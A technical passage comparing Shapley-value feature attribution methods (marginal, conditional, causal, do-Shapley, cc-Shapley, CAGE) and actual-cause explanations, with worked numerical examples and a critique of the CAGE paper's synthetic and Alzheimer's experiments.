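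*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats do-Shapley and causal Shapley values as two names for the same thing. They agree for the best predictor of the mixed model. The inputs include every direct cause of Y and none of its effects, and there are no hidden common causes, so f correctly predicts the result of any intervention on the features. The values also agree if we define Y as the output of the model. But they can differ widely when a network uses effects of the target or has learned a function that is far from the best one.

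The chain in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* shows this difference. It has the same structure as the farm, X → M → Y, with averages of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 for X, and noise of variance 0.1 in the equations for M and Y. The paper explains a row where all three variables equal 1, and it predicts each variable from the other two. The do-Shapley scores in the last column are calculated from the same equations.

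| Target | Best predictor | Conditional | Causal | do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | M | X 0.250, M 0.250 | X 0.250, M 0.250 | X 0.250, M 0.250 |
| M | ½X + ½Y | X 0.306, Y 0.194 | X 0.375, Y 0.125 | X 0.500, Y 0 |
| X | 0.5 + ⁵⁄₇(M − 0.5) | M 0.219, Y 0.139 | M 0.357, Y 0 | M 0, Y 0 |

When the target is X, none of the inputs causes it. Causal removal moves the credit from Y to M, because the predictor uses M and the scores must add up to the prediction. The scores describe the function correctly, but are misleading if read as a list of the causes of X.

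The same problem limits a theoretical result about CAGE. Breuer and colleagues state that a feature with no causal effect on the target gets a score of zero, but their proof assumes the stronger condition that the feature has no effect on the model's *prediction*. If we predict soil moisture on the farm from water and yield, the best predictor averages the two and lowers the error by 1.5. Their definition splits this reduction into 0.875 for yield and 0.625 for water, although yield has no effect on soil moisture.

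X and M tie in the first row of the table partly because M is exactly as far above its average as X in that row. The paper takes the tie as evidence that Shapley averaging cannot separate a direct cause from an indirect one, but if M were 1.2 instead of 1, X would still get 0.25 and M would get 0.45. Averaged over all rows with squared error, the scores are 0.125 for X and 0.225 for M. They differ because M has noise of its own, so they would be nearly equal in a chain with very little noise.

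The paper's alternative, called probabilistic causal impact, measures how much the actual outcome would change if someone changed a variable. It gives M 0.283 and X 0.249 for the same row, or 0.319 and 0.186 if it also holds the other input fixed in some of the comparisons. The paper acknowledges that ranking the nearer cause higher is a convention. The method needs a fitted model of the whole causal process, including its noise.

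### What do-Shapley values cost

Do-Shapley requires at least a complete causal graph, and it must be possible to derive the result of every intervention from observational data. Parafita and colleagues use the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. People of different ages have different levels of education, so comparing the average salaries of people with and without a degree would partly measure the effect of age. Comparing people of the same age and then averaging over all ages gives the effect of education. Each set of features may need a different formula of this kind, with its own models to estimate the terms. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to about a million for twenty.

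Parafita and colleagues avoid the separate formulas by training one structural causal model with the known graph, whose equations can be neural networks. They then make each intervention in this model and average the results. If the observed distribution and the graph determine the answer, any model that matches both gives the same answer, even if its equations differ from the true ones. Errors in the fitted distribution, however, carry over to the scores.

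Their method also skips sets of features that must have the same value as a smaller set. In the mixed model, setting X₁ cannot change Y once X₂ and X₄ are set, but this removes only two of the 16 sets. In an unbranched chain, it would remove nearly all of them, because only the last link that is set matters. A chain of 20 features would leave just 21 values to calculate. The method can skip fewer sets in graphs with many branches, and the exact calculation still takes exponential time in general. The usual remedy is to sample random orders, as with ordinary Shapley values.

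### Observing a feature while setting the others

A doctor looking for signs of a disease cares about its symptoms, which do-Shapley would score at zero. The cc-Shapley value of Martin and Haufe is closer to what such a doctor needs. It observes the feature in question and intervenes only on the others, which Martin and Haufe call its context. Feature j contributes

E[ Y | X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ],

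and the usual Shapley weights average this over all sets S of other features. On the farm, income would get credit as a sign of the yield. But setting income from outside cuts it off from both yield and crop price, so it can no longer make the price look informative. The price gets zero, as breakfast does in the diabetes example. Martin and Haufe assume that the causal structure is known and has no hidden common causes.

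For the row of the mixed model where only X₁ departed from its usual behaviour, the methods give these scores:

| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Conditional | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 2.60 |
| Causal, do-Shapley | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 2.60 |
| Asymmetric, in causal order | 2.60 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 3.32 |

The cc-Shapley score of X₁ equals its causal score because X₁ has no causes, so observing it and setting it lead to the same predictions. The cc-Shapley score of X₂ is nearly four times its causal score. When X₂ comes first in the ordering, it counts as a sign of a high X₄. This association isn't spurious in Martin and Haufe's sense, because no collider is involved.

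The cc-Shapley scores add up to more than the prediction's deviation from average. The method treats a feature as an observation while measuring its contribution and as an intervention once it has joined the context. As features are added in order, the value at the end of one step therefore no longer matches the value at the start of the next. The scores can still show how informative each feature is in its causal context, but they are not shares of the 2.6 deviation.

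## What does the CAGE experiment show about multilayer perceptrons?

The scores for the mixed model above are exact and describe the best possible predictor, whereas Breuer and colleagues, who published that model, estimated scores for models they had trained. In their perceptrons, an intermediate kept part of its importance and the root cause got little. They took this as a sign that a perceptron can use only some of the causal information, but a perfect predictor would produce the same pattern. Their linear regression result, which they treat as the success, is the one that needs explaining.

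### How CAGE computes a score

CAGE is SAGE with causal removal. Besides the model and the data, it needs the same causal knowledge as the *shapr* software: groups of features in causal order, and the source of any dependence within each group. The algorithm then repeats these steps many times:

1. Pick a random row and a random order of the features. Compute the loss for this row if the model gave its average prediction.
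2. Fix the first feature at its value in the row. Go through the groups in causal order and draw a value for each missing feature, given the values in the groups before it.
3. Repeat the drawing several times, average the model's predictions and compute the loss of that average. The drop in loss is the feature's credit.
4. Fix the next feature as well, and continue until no feature is missing.

A feature's score is its average credit over all repetitions. If hidden common causes link the features in a group, the algorithm draws each missing feature separately, which loses the correlation between them. This can affect the scores for a network in which the effect of one input depends on another, but not for a linear model, because its average prediction depends only on the average of each input.

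Breuer and colleagues compare CAGE with conventional SAGE. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal, but their practical algorithm draws missing values independently of the known ones. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less.

### The synthetic results

One of the three synthetic data sets has three independent causes with equal effects, and another comes from the mixed model. The remaining one, which Breuer and colleagues call Markovian, has these equations:

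X₁ = noise

X₃ = noise (standard deviation 2)

X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + noise

Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃ + noise

The other noise terms have variance 1, and the variables are again measured from their averages. X₂ is an intermediate with a total effect of 2. The root causes X₁ and X₃ each have a total effect of 3, of which 1 is direct and 2 passes through X₂.

For each data set, Breuer and colleagues fitted a linear regression and a perceptron with the default settings of scikit-learn, which give it one hidden layer of 100 units. They describe the scores as follows:

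| Data | Linear regression | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | SAGE and CAGE agree | SAGE and CAGE agree |
| Markovian | X₂ scores highest under SAGE and lowest, with almost nothing, under CAGE | SAGE scores resemble those for linear regression; under CAGE, X₂ loses importance but keeps some |
| Mixed | SAGE scores follow the coefficients; CAGE lowers the scores of effects | SAGE scores do not follow the coefficients; CAGE lowers the scores of effects, and the root cause X₁ gets little |

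The CAGE paper argues that the scores for linear regression closely match each feature's causal contribution. It also argues that more complex models learn only statistical correlations, so the explanation loses the causal knowledge that the user supplies.

However, linear regression learns from the same correlations and has no access to the causal graph either. In both cases, the user supplies the causal knowledge that CAGE uses. The model affects the scores only through the function it computes, so CAGE must give a linear regression and a perceptron the same scores if they compute the same function, apart from sampling error. Here the best predictor is f = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, which both models can represent, so with enough data both should come close to it.

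### What the scores should have been

The equations determine the correct CAGE scores for this function. Substituting the equation for X₂ gives f = 3X₁ + 3X₃ + 2n₂, where n₂ is the noise in X₂. The total credit to divide is the variance of f, which is 9 + 36 + 4 = 49. As before, v(S) is the total minus what the prediction from S misses.

| Fixed | Prediction under causal removal | What it misses | Variance missed | v(S) |
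|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | everything | 49 | 0 |
| X₁ | 3x₁ | 3X₃ + 2n₂ | 40 | 9 |
| X₂ | 2x₂ | X₁ + X₃ | 5 | 44 |
| X₃ | 3x₃ | 3X₁ + 2n₂ | 13 | 36 |
| X₁, X₂ | x₁ + 2x₂ | X₃ | 4 | 45 |
| X₁, X₃ | 3x₁ + 3x₃ | 2n₂ | 4 | 45 |
| X₂, X₃ | 2x₂ + x₃ | X₁ | 1 | 48 |
| All three | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ | nothing | 0 | 49 |

Averaging over the six orders gives

φ(X₁) = ⅓ (9) + ⅙ (45 − 44) + ⅙ (45 − 36) + ⅓ (49 − 48) = 5

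φ(X₂) = ⅓ (44) + ⅙ (45 − 9) + ⅙ (48 − 36) + ⅓ (49 − 45) = 24

φ(X₃) = ⅓ (36) + ⅙ (45 − 9) + ⅙ (48 − 44) + ⅓ (49 − 45) = 20

X₂ should therefore have the highest score, with almost half the credit. It comes before both of its causes in a third of the orders, and fixing it in those orders removes 44 of the 49 units of error. Those orders alone bring its score above 14.

X₂ also ranks first under the other removal rules, and under either reading of two ambiguous points in the published description. The first, which also arises in the mixed model, is whether the 2 for X₃ is a standard deviation or a variance. The second is whether X₂ has noise. It does in the paper's appendix, but the main text describes X₂ as completely determined by its causes.

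| Calculation | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 3 | 34 | 12 | 49 |
| Conditional removal | 4.7 | 26.0 | 18.3 | 49 |
| Causal removal | 5 | 24 | 20 | 49 |
| Causal removal, X₃ has variance 2 | 5 | 16 | 10 | 31 |
| Causal removal, X₂ has no noise | 5 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Causal removal, both changes | 5 | 12 | 10 | 27 |

In the fifth row, X₂ ties with X₃. Under causal removal, X₂ gets 44 to 52 per cent of the credit in every version.

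The perceptron's result fits these numbers. Its score for X₂ should fall when CAGE replaces SAGE but stay well above zero. If SAGE uses marginal removal, the score should fall from 34 to 24. The root cause's small score in the mixed model is also unsurprising, since its exact share there is only 18 per cent.

Breuer and colleagues justify X₂'s near-zero score in the linear model by a property they call causal irrelevance, which gives a score of zero to features without a causal effect. But X₂ has a causal effect, because an intervention that raises it by one unit raises Y by two. This is true even if X₂'s causes predict it perfectly.

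The difference matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose features. Leaving out X₂ raises the lowest achievable error from 1 to 5, while leaving out X₁ raises it to 1.5 and X₃ to 1.8. Someone who dropped X₂ because of its near-zero score would therefore lose the most accuracy. Correct Shapley scores aren't a safe guide either, because X₃ scores four times as high as X₁ even though the two are almost equally easy to replace. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that meeting the Shapley requirements alone does not make a score suitable for selecting features.

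### Why might X₂ have scored near zero?

The code may have added causes before their effects, although the published algorithm uses random orders. In that case, X₁ would get 9, X₃ 36, and X₂ only the 4 units that come from its own noise. If X₂ had no noise, it would get 0.

This order would also fit the tendency Breuer and colleagues cite for people to often name the root cause as a main cause of an outcome. They welcome the credit that CAGE gives to root causes for this reason. Heskes and colleagues discuss the same tendency, but associate it with asymmetric Shapley values, which put causes first. They associate the ordinary average over all orders with a different theory, in which people imagine several scenarios before judging what caused an outcome.

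A programming error could also produce the result. If the code redrew X₂ from its causes even after fixing it, fixing X₂ would never change the prediction. The scores would then be 9, 0 and 36, which add up to 45 instead of 49.

Breuer and colleagues report that CAGE tends to give lower absolute scores than SAGE, and suggest that the calculations, the structure of the data or a reduction in outliers might be responsible. In the Markovian model, the highest score should fall from 34 to 24, but the combined score of X₁ and X₃ should rise from 15 to 25. In each repetition, the credits add up to the loss of the average prediction minus the loss of the full prediction, whichever removal rule the method uses. The two methods' totals are therefore worth checking. If they clearly differ, there is probably an error in the code or in how the results were rescaled.

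The regression itself is a less likely source. If X₂ had no noise, several linear functions would fit equally well, including 3x₁ + 3x₃, for which CAGE would correctly give X₂ a score of 0. But scikit-learn would pick x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, because it chooses the function with the smallest sum of squared weights. A function without X₂ would also give X₂ a score of 0 under SAGE with marginal removal, whereas Breuer and colleagues report that X₂ had the highest SAGE score. If X₂ had noise, a regression on 1,000 training rows would estimate its weight with a standard error of about 0.03 around the true value of 2.

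Chance is also an unlikely explanation, unless there were very few repetitions. For the true function, the credit of X₂ in a single repetition has a standard deviation of about 47. After 1,000 repetitions, the standard error of its score is about 1.5, far too small for chance to turn 24 into 0.

Using too few draws to fill in the missing features causes a different error. With M draws per step, the average of the predictions is noisy, which raises the expected loss at every step except the first and the last. For the linear models here, this moves each score away from the average score (49/3, or about 16.3) by 1/M of its distance from that average. With 10 draws, the score of X₂ would rise from 24 to 24.8 and that of X₁ would fall from 5 to 3.9. Too few draws could therefore help explain a low score for a root cause, but not a low score for X₂.

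Finally, the plotted scores may come from different equations than the ones in the appendix. The main text and the appendix differ on the noise in X₂, although removing that noise would not be enough to produce the result.

None of these explanations is complete, because the perceptron's score for X₂ stayed above zero. Adding causes first, or redrawing X₂ by mistake, would affect the perceptron in the same way if it had learned the same function. So either the functions differed or something else changed between the two runs.

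### Where the perceptron could differ

Like Kernel SHAP, CAGE can run a perceptron on inputs unlike any in its training data. When it fixes X₂ and draws X₁ and X₃ independently of it, X₂ may be far from the sum of its causes. The difference between X₂ and that sum has a standard deviation of 1 in the data and about 3.3 in these artificial inputs. It exceeds three units in roughly 37 per cent of the artificial inputs, compared with 0.3 per cent of real rows. A linear regression extends the same straight-line relationship to such inputs, but a perceptron may not.

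If X₂ has no noise, the perceptron's output for such inputs also depends on its starting weights, as with the noiseless soil moisture. Its CAGE scores could then differ from the linear regression's even if the two made the same predictions for every row in the data.

The mixed model provides some evidence of a real difference between the functions, because the perceptron's SAGE scores did not follow the coefficients there. Incomplete training, artificial inputs or sampling error could also explain this. Breuer and colleagues do not report test errors, the number of training rows or the results of repeated runs for the synthetic experiments, which would help to separate these explanations. A difference under ordinary SAGE can't result from a failure to use the causal knowledge supplied to CAGE, since SAGE doesn't use any causal knowledge.

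### Alzheimer's disease

Breuer and colleagues also tested CAGE on medical data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which follows how the disease develops. After cleaning the data, they had 1,500 cases and used seven features to predict whether a person had Alzheimer's. Four were age, sex, education and the number of copies of the gene variant APOE4. The other three were biological measurements: amyloid beta and phosphorylated tau, two proteins associated with the disease, and FDG, which indicates how much glucose the brain uses.

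The CAGE researchers based the causal order on a graph that others had compiled from biological and medical studies. They put age, sex, education and APOE4 first, then amyloid beta, then tau and FDG together. They also assumed that hidden common causes linked the features within the first group and within the last.

The CAGE experiment used a perceptron with five hidden layers of 32 to 128 units and a random forest of 200 trees. On the held-out quarter of the data, the perceptron was right 85 per cent of the time and the forest 88 per cent, a difference of about 11 of the 375 people in the test set.

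The two models ranked the features similarly, except that education and APOE4 were more important in the forest. SAGE and CAGE also gave similar results. CAGE lowered the scores of tau and FDG more than those of other features, but it did not concentrate importance on the root causes. Breuer and colleagues say this may be because the models learned only correlations and not the causal structure, or because the partial causal order left out knowledge that CAGE needed.

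The exact calculations suggest a further reason, which is that averaging over all orders can keep a root cause's share small even with a perfect model and a complete graph, as in the mixed model. The lower scores of tau and FDG are not evidence about what the networks learned either, because causal removal shifts credit from effects to their causes even for the true function of the Markovian model.

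These data can't settle the question because nobody knows the correct scores. Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is based on observational studies, that there may be hidden common causes, and that the effects in the graph may be weak. A small difference between SAGE and CAGE could mean that the features in the earlier groups only weakly predict those in the later ones.

### What a decisive repeat would report

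The most useful addition would be to run the same code on the true function, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, without any training. The scores should be close to 5, 24 and 20. If X₂ scored near zero, the fault would lie in the code or its input data, and the comparison between linear regression and the perceptron would not show what either had learned. Breuer and colleagues refer to a code repository, which would be the place to start.

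It would also help to know how well each trained model fits. On new data, the lowest possible squared error is 1, and a model that relied only on X₁ and X₃ would have an error of at least 5. Smaller departures from the true function change the scores less than one might expect. For example, a model with weights of 1.5 on all three features has an error of 1.25, but its CAGE score for X₂ is still 20.6. If a perceptron has a test error near 1 but a very different score for X₂, the difference probably comes from its behaviour on the artificial inputs. Comparing its output with the true function on those inputs would test this directly.

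A repeat of the experiment also needs two kinds of error bar. The first covers the random choice of rows, orders and draws used to score a single model. Covert and colleagues show that the variance of SAGE estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions, and they use this to calculate confidence intervals as the algorithm runs. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the range between the highest and lowest scores. CAGE would need about 66,000 repetitions to reach that 1 per cent threshold for the true function in the Markovian model. The second error bar covers differences between perceptrons trained with different random seeds. More repetitions would not reduce it, so the experimenters would have to train several networks.

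Later studies of other methods compare scores with known answers. *Causal SHAP* (2025) reports the root mean squared error between computed scores and the correct ones. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measures how strongly the scores correlate with the effects of interventions. For root causes, the paper's own method reached a nearly perfect correlation, causal Shapley values a slightly lower one, and conditional SHAP a considerably lower one.

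A repeat of the CAGE experiment should compare the size of each score with its exact value, as well as checking correlation. In the Markovian model, the causal Shapley value of X₁ for a single row is 2x₁, while its total effect on the prediction is 3x₁. The two correlate perfectly across rows, but the score is always a third too small as a measure of the total effect. If the scores for several well-fitted perceptrons and the linear regression were all close to 5, 24 and 20, there would be no difference between the models to explain.

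## Which explanation is faithful when the function ignores a real cause?

Even if a repeat of the CAGE experiment gave every model the correct scores, a reader would still need to know what the scores measure. For the farm's best predictor, f(x, m) = m, raising the water input by one unit with the moisture input fixed leaves the prediction unchanged, but giving a field one more unit of water raises the prediction by 1 on average, because the water raises the soil moisture.

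The first statement is only about the function, while the second is also about the farm's equation for soil moisture. If moisture caused water instead, as in the reversed model, the second statement would be false, even though the network and its data would be the same.

A faithful explanation correctly describes what the trained function does. A score of zero for water is faithful as a measure of whether the function depends on that input, but wrong as a measure of how the prediction would respond to irrigation.

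### The case for giving water no credit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal with a two-input example. The inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above average, and conditional removal gives each input ¼. Marginal removal gives the second input zero because it can't affect the output.

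Their argument relies on the distinction between a feature in the world and the number entered into the program. Changing the number in the water column leaves the number in the moisture column unchanged. Averaging the output over the other inputs after such a change gives exactly the formula for marginal removal. This requires only the causal knowledge that a program's inputs cause its output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but approximated it with marginal removal, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think marginal removal is the right definition, and they warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

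Conditional removal can credit an input that the function f ignores. The Shapley value's rule of zero credit for zero contribution doesn't prevent this, because it applies to v, the worth of each set of features, rather than to f. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) therefore add a requirement for f, which they call Dummy. It gives zero credit to any input that never changes the output. They fitted a sparse linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten variables, but conditional removal also credited the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who has required a model to ignore a feature could see such a score and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

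Some of their other criticism is about how to estimate conditional removal. If the explainer uses only training rows that exactly match the known values, and every field has a unique amount of water, then knowing the water identifies one field. Every input then gets the same credit, whatever the function. A better model of how water and moisture vary together would avoid this problem but would still give credit to water.

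### Inputs that never occur

Marginal removal has a different weakness, noted earlier for Kernel SHAP. It can run the model on off-support inputs, which are combinations that the data-generating process does not produce. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Filling in the third independently of the others almost always breaks this relationship.

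The effect on the explanation can be large. Take the chain in which soil moisture is almost the same number as water, M = X + noise of variance 0.01, and compare two functions:

f(x, m) = m

g(x, m) = m + 3 max(0, x − m − ½)

The extra term in g is zero unless water exceeds moisture by more than half a unit. That is five standard deviations of the noise, and it happens in about three fields in ten million. A perceptron needs only one more hidden unit to compute it. But if the water comes from one field and the moisture from another, the term is active about 36 per cent of the time. For a field with x = 1 and m = 1, both functions predict 1, and the SHAP scores are:

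| Removal rule | Water, f | Moisture, f | Water, g | Moisture, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Marginal removal gives opposite explanations of two functions that no realistic test set could tell apart.

A defender of marginal removal can reply that g does depend on water. For a field with x = 2 that the farmer has drained to m = 0, f predicts 0 and g predicts 4.5. Anyone planning to install drains would want to know this, and the conditional scores would not show it. That seems right, but it makes the score for g a warning about unusual fields, and the score is misleading as an explanation of why an ordinary field got its prediction.

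Kumar and colleagues also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this weakness. The attackers built models that discriminate against real people based on a protected attribute but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

Conditional removal avoids such inputs, but it requires a model of how the removed features depend on the known ones, for every set of known features. Its scores also depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. Suppose the farm's data include a second, identical moisture column that the network ignores. Water then adds to the accuracy only if it comes before both moisture columns, which happens in a third of the orders instead of half. Its share of the SAGE credit falls from 25 to 17 per cent, although the function and the farm are the same. Kumar and colleagues point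 out that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree for this reason.

Marginal removal would give the unused copy a score of zero. But if the network uses both columns, their marginal scores depend on how training happened to split the weight between them, even though that split doesn't affect the prediction for any real field.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes it as controversial.

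### When credit for an unused input helps

Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two rules is not a flaw in the Shapley value, since each rule suits some applications. In one example, they predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional removal still credited body mass index, because it correlates with the inputs the model used.

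Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores to detect bias. A company may delete a sensitive attribute from its data while the model reconstructs much of it from other columns, and conditional scores can reveal the connection, though the paper acknowledges that ordinary correlation analysis can find such stand-ins too. The score for body mass index shows that someone who knew only a person's body mass index could partly predict the model's output. It does not show that the model infers body mass index as a step in its calculation.

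In the gene search, switching to an elastic net was an alternative to changing the removal rule. An elastic net is a linear model that tends to spread weight across correlated inputs instead of picking one. Its marginal scores recovered more of the true genes than the sparse model's marginal scores did, and about as many as the sparse model's conditional scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. For someone who wants to learn about the world, changing the model can therefore work as well as changing the explanation.

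Chen and colleagues hope that future work will remove the conflict by rewriting models in terms of independent factors, for which the two rules agree. But the farm example shows that more than one set of independent factors can fit the same data. Moisture is water plus independent noise, so f can be written as x + n, and each of these two factors accounts for half the variance of the prediction. But one can also start from moisture and use the part of water that moisture doesn't predict, x − ½m, as the second factor. Moisture then accounts for all the variance. Choosing between these two pairs of factors means deciding whether water causes moisture or moisture causes water.

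### Credit for what happens through other inputs

People who want causal removal have a different objection to marginal removal: nobody can change a real field or a real person one column at a time. In Chen and colleagues' own loan example, an applicant who cuts their spending will also change their savings and perhaps their debts, so the bank's formula will receive several new numbers. An applicant who wants to know the effect of spending less needs an answer that includes all of these changes.

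Causal removal follows these consequences, so it gives credit to a root cause that the function doesn't use. But the explanation can then be wrong about the world as well as about the function. Kumar and colleagues see a related and significant limitation in asymmetric Shapley values, because the results in Frye and colleagues' experiments depend strongly on how much causal knowledge the user supplies.

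A causal Shapley value is also an indirect answer to the applicant's question. Averaging over the orders in which features are added reduces a root cause's credit. For a field with x = 1 and m = 1, water gets a credit of only ½, although its full effect is 1. If the question is what an intervention would do to the prediction, reporting that effect is simpler than dividing it among the features.

### How to test what a network relies on

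Several experiments can check an explanation without importance scores, and each shows something different. The table applies them to three functions for the same nearly noiseless chain. The results come from the equations and assume unlimited data.

| Test | m | ½x + ½m | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction if x rises by 1 and m stays fixed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average change in prediction if water rises by 1 and moisture follows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
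| Typical change in prediction if fields with the same moisture swap water values | 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Change in error from that swap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in error after retraining without water | 0 | −0.003 | −0.010 |

Varying one input while holding the others fixed tests directly whether the function uses that input. Any change in the output proves that it does. If the output does not change, the function ignores the input at the points tested but may still use it elsewhere, as g does. For this chain, raising x by a whole unit creates an off-support input, so it is worth also trying changes of about 0.1 and reporting both results.

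Letting moisture respond when irrigation changes gives the same answer for all three functions. This test shows how irrigation would change the prediction, but not which column the network reads, so it can't distinguish a network that ignores water from one that ignores moisture.

Conditional permutation, the swap behind Fisher and colleagues' conditional reliance, keeps the combinations realistic. It never changes the expected error here, even for the function that uses only water. That function's predictions do change, by about 0.14, so an experimenter can detect its reliance on water by recording the change in output instead of the change in error. Few rows match exactly when measurements are continuous, so the experimenter has to group similar rows or model how water varies at a given moisture.

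Retraining without a feature, as Vowels did, shows whether the remaining inputs can replace it, but the result describes a new network. In the last column of the table, the original function depends only on water, yet a network retrained without water predicts slightly better. This improvement does not mean that the original network ignored water.

Comparing random seeds means repeating the other tests on networks trained from different seeds. If the first row were 0 for one seed and 1 for another, each result could faithfully describe its own network, but neither would describe what this kind of training generally produces. Agreement across seeds would support a claim about the training procedure, but not about the farm.

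### Tests that assume their answer

Researchers often compare explanations by deleting or restoring inputs in order of importance and measuring how the prediction changes. The test has to fill in the missing inputs with some values, and it tends to favour the explanation that fills them in the same way.

In their loan test, Chen and colleagues reset applicants' features to the average. For a linear model, this moves the output by the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is also the feature's marginal score. Resetting features in order of marginal score therefore had to lower the predicted log odds of default at least as fast as any other order. The experiment illustrates what marginal scores mean but is not independent evidence for them. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, because they used the weight times the distance from the average as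 the correct answer when measuring the errors of both kinds of score.

The bias can also run the other way. Consider again the field with x = 2 and m = 1, where conditional SHAP gives all the credit to water and marginal SHAP gives it all to moisture. Start with both inputs missing, restore the higher-scoring one first, and see how far the prediction rises:

| How the test fills in the missing input | Water restored first | Moisture restored first | Winner |
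|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | Marginal SHAP |
| Conditional | 2 | 1 | Conditional SHAP |

Each explanation does best on its own test. Similarly, *Causal Integrated Gradients* evaluates scores by how well they correlate with the effects of interventions, which favours causal methods. That standard is reasonable if the reader wants to know those effects, but meeting it doesn't make the scores more faithful to the function in general.

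*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines relevance by logical rules instead of deletion. An input is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any condition were removed. The paper proves that, for functions of yes-or-no inputs, Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. The field above is a similar case with continuous inputs. The rule "if m = 1, the prediction is 1" doesn't include water, but conditional SHAP gives water all the credit. This standard helps someone who wants to know what fixed the output, but it would again give a root cause no credit for acting through another input.

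### Actual causes in a benefits programme

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, replace scores with a yes-or-no definition of a cause. They combine a trained network with a causal model of its inputs, in which every variable is either true or false. Following a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, a set of input values is an actual cause of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

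1. The values and the prediction both occurred.
2. Changing the values would change the prediction, possibly while holding some other inputs at their actual values. The inputs held fixed are called a contingency, and all remaining inputs follow their causal equations.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

Suppose a field on the farm has plenty of water and moist soil, and its predicted yield is high. Moisture is an actual cause of that prediction. Under the causal model, water is also an actual cause, because less water would have meant drier soil and a lower prediction. If we treat the inputs as independent, moisture is still a cause but water is not.

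The answer can depend heavily on the assumed equations. In one of Strobel and colleagues' examples, a bank's network classifies a loan applicant with a low income and high expenses as high risk. Low income alone is a cause of this classification under their causal model, but only in combination with another feature if the inputs are treated as independent. The causal model's explanation relies on an odd implication of the published equations. Because of how they combine causes with noise, a high income would have lowered this applicant's expenses and yet turned their cash flow negative.

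Strobel and colleagues' case study concerns SNAP, the largest food assistance programme in the United States. Each year the government reinvestigates a small sample of households to measure how often officials made errors. The researchers trained a perceptron with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units to predict which households' cases contain an error. Ten of its 20 yes-or-no inputs record basic facts, such as whether the household has an elderly member. The other ten, such as whether the household has an elderly or disabled member, follow from these facts under the programme's regulations.

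After cleaning, the data covered 43,771 households. The network was right for 62.8 per cent of the test households, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right for 60.3 per cent. The households it flagged for review had only 11 distinct combinations of inputs, and Strobel and colleagues computed every actual cause for each combination.

Strobel and colleagues found a median of 23 causes with the causal model and 50 when they treated all 20 inputs as independent. They then took the 1,118 causes found under independence, made each change again and recalculated the ten derived inputs. The network still flagged the household in 167 cases (14.9 per cent). Strobel and colleagues call these 167 causes spurious.

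These 167 are true statements about the function. If someone typed in the changed values and left the other columns alone, the network would stop flagging the household. But the columns could then contradict each other. For example, a record could show no elderly and no disabled member but still have "yes" for "elderly or disabled", which no real household's record does. Because the regulations fix the derived inputs exactly, this is a very clear case for taking dependencies into account.

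"Spurious" also has a narrower meaning here than failing to be an actual cause. The second condition allows a contingency to hold every other input at its actual value, which reproduces the independent calculation. Any cause found under independence therefore meets that condition under the causal model, and can fail to be an actual cause only by being larger than necessary. The check behind the 14.9 per cent is stricter because it lets all the derived inputs respond. In Strobel and colleagues' own loan example, it would reject a negative cash flow, which counts as a cause only if another input stays at its actual value.

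The causal version also allows impossible households. It can change "eligible" without changing the facts that determine eligibility. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that no caseworker could make such a change. Their algorithm can restrict changes to chosen inputs, but a contingency could still hold a derived input fixed while the facts that determine it change.

They also compared the two approaches on randomly generated causal models with networks trained on them. Treating the inputs as independent produced 59 per cent more causes than the other approach but recovered only a third of the correct ones. Of the causes it found, 20.7 per cent were correct, 5.0 per cent were spurious, and 74.3 per cent worked but were larger than necessary, because they listed several inputs when changing one would have changed the others.

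The 14.9 per cent figure comes from 11 input combinations, one weak predictor and a simplified version of the regulations that leaves out deductions and state waivers. Strobel and colleagues warn against treating it as a general estimate. The problem it illustrates would remain in a more accurate network, but the percentage could be very different.

### Looking for causes of hidden units

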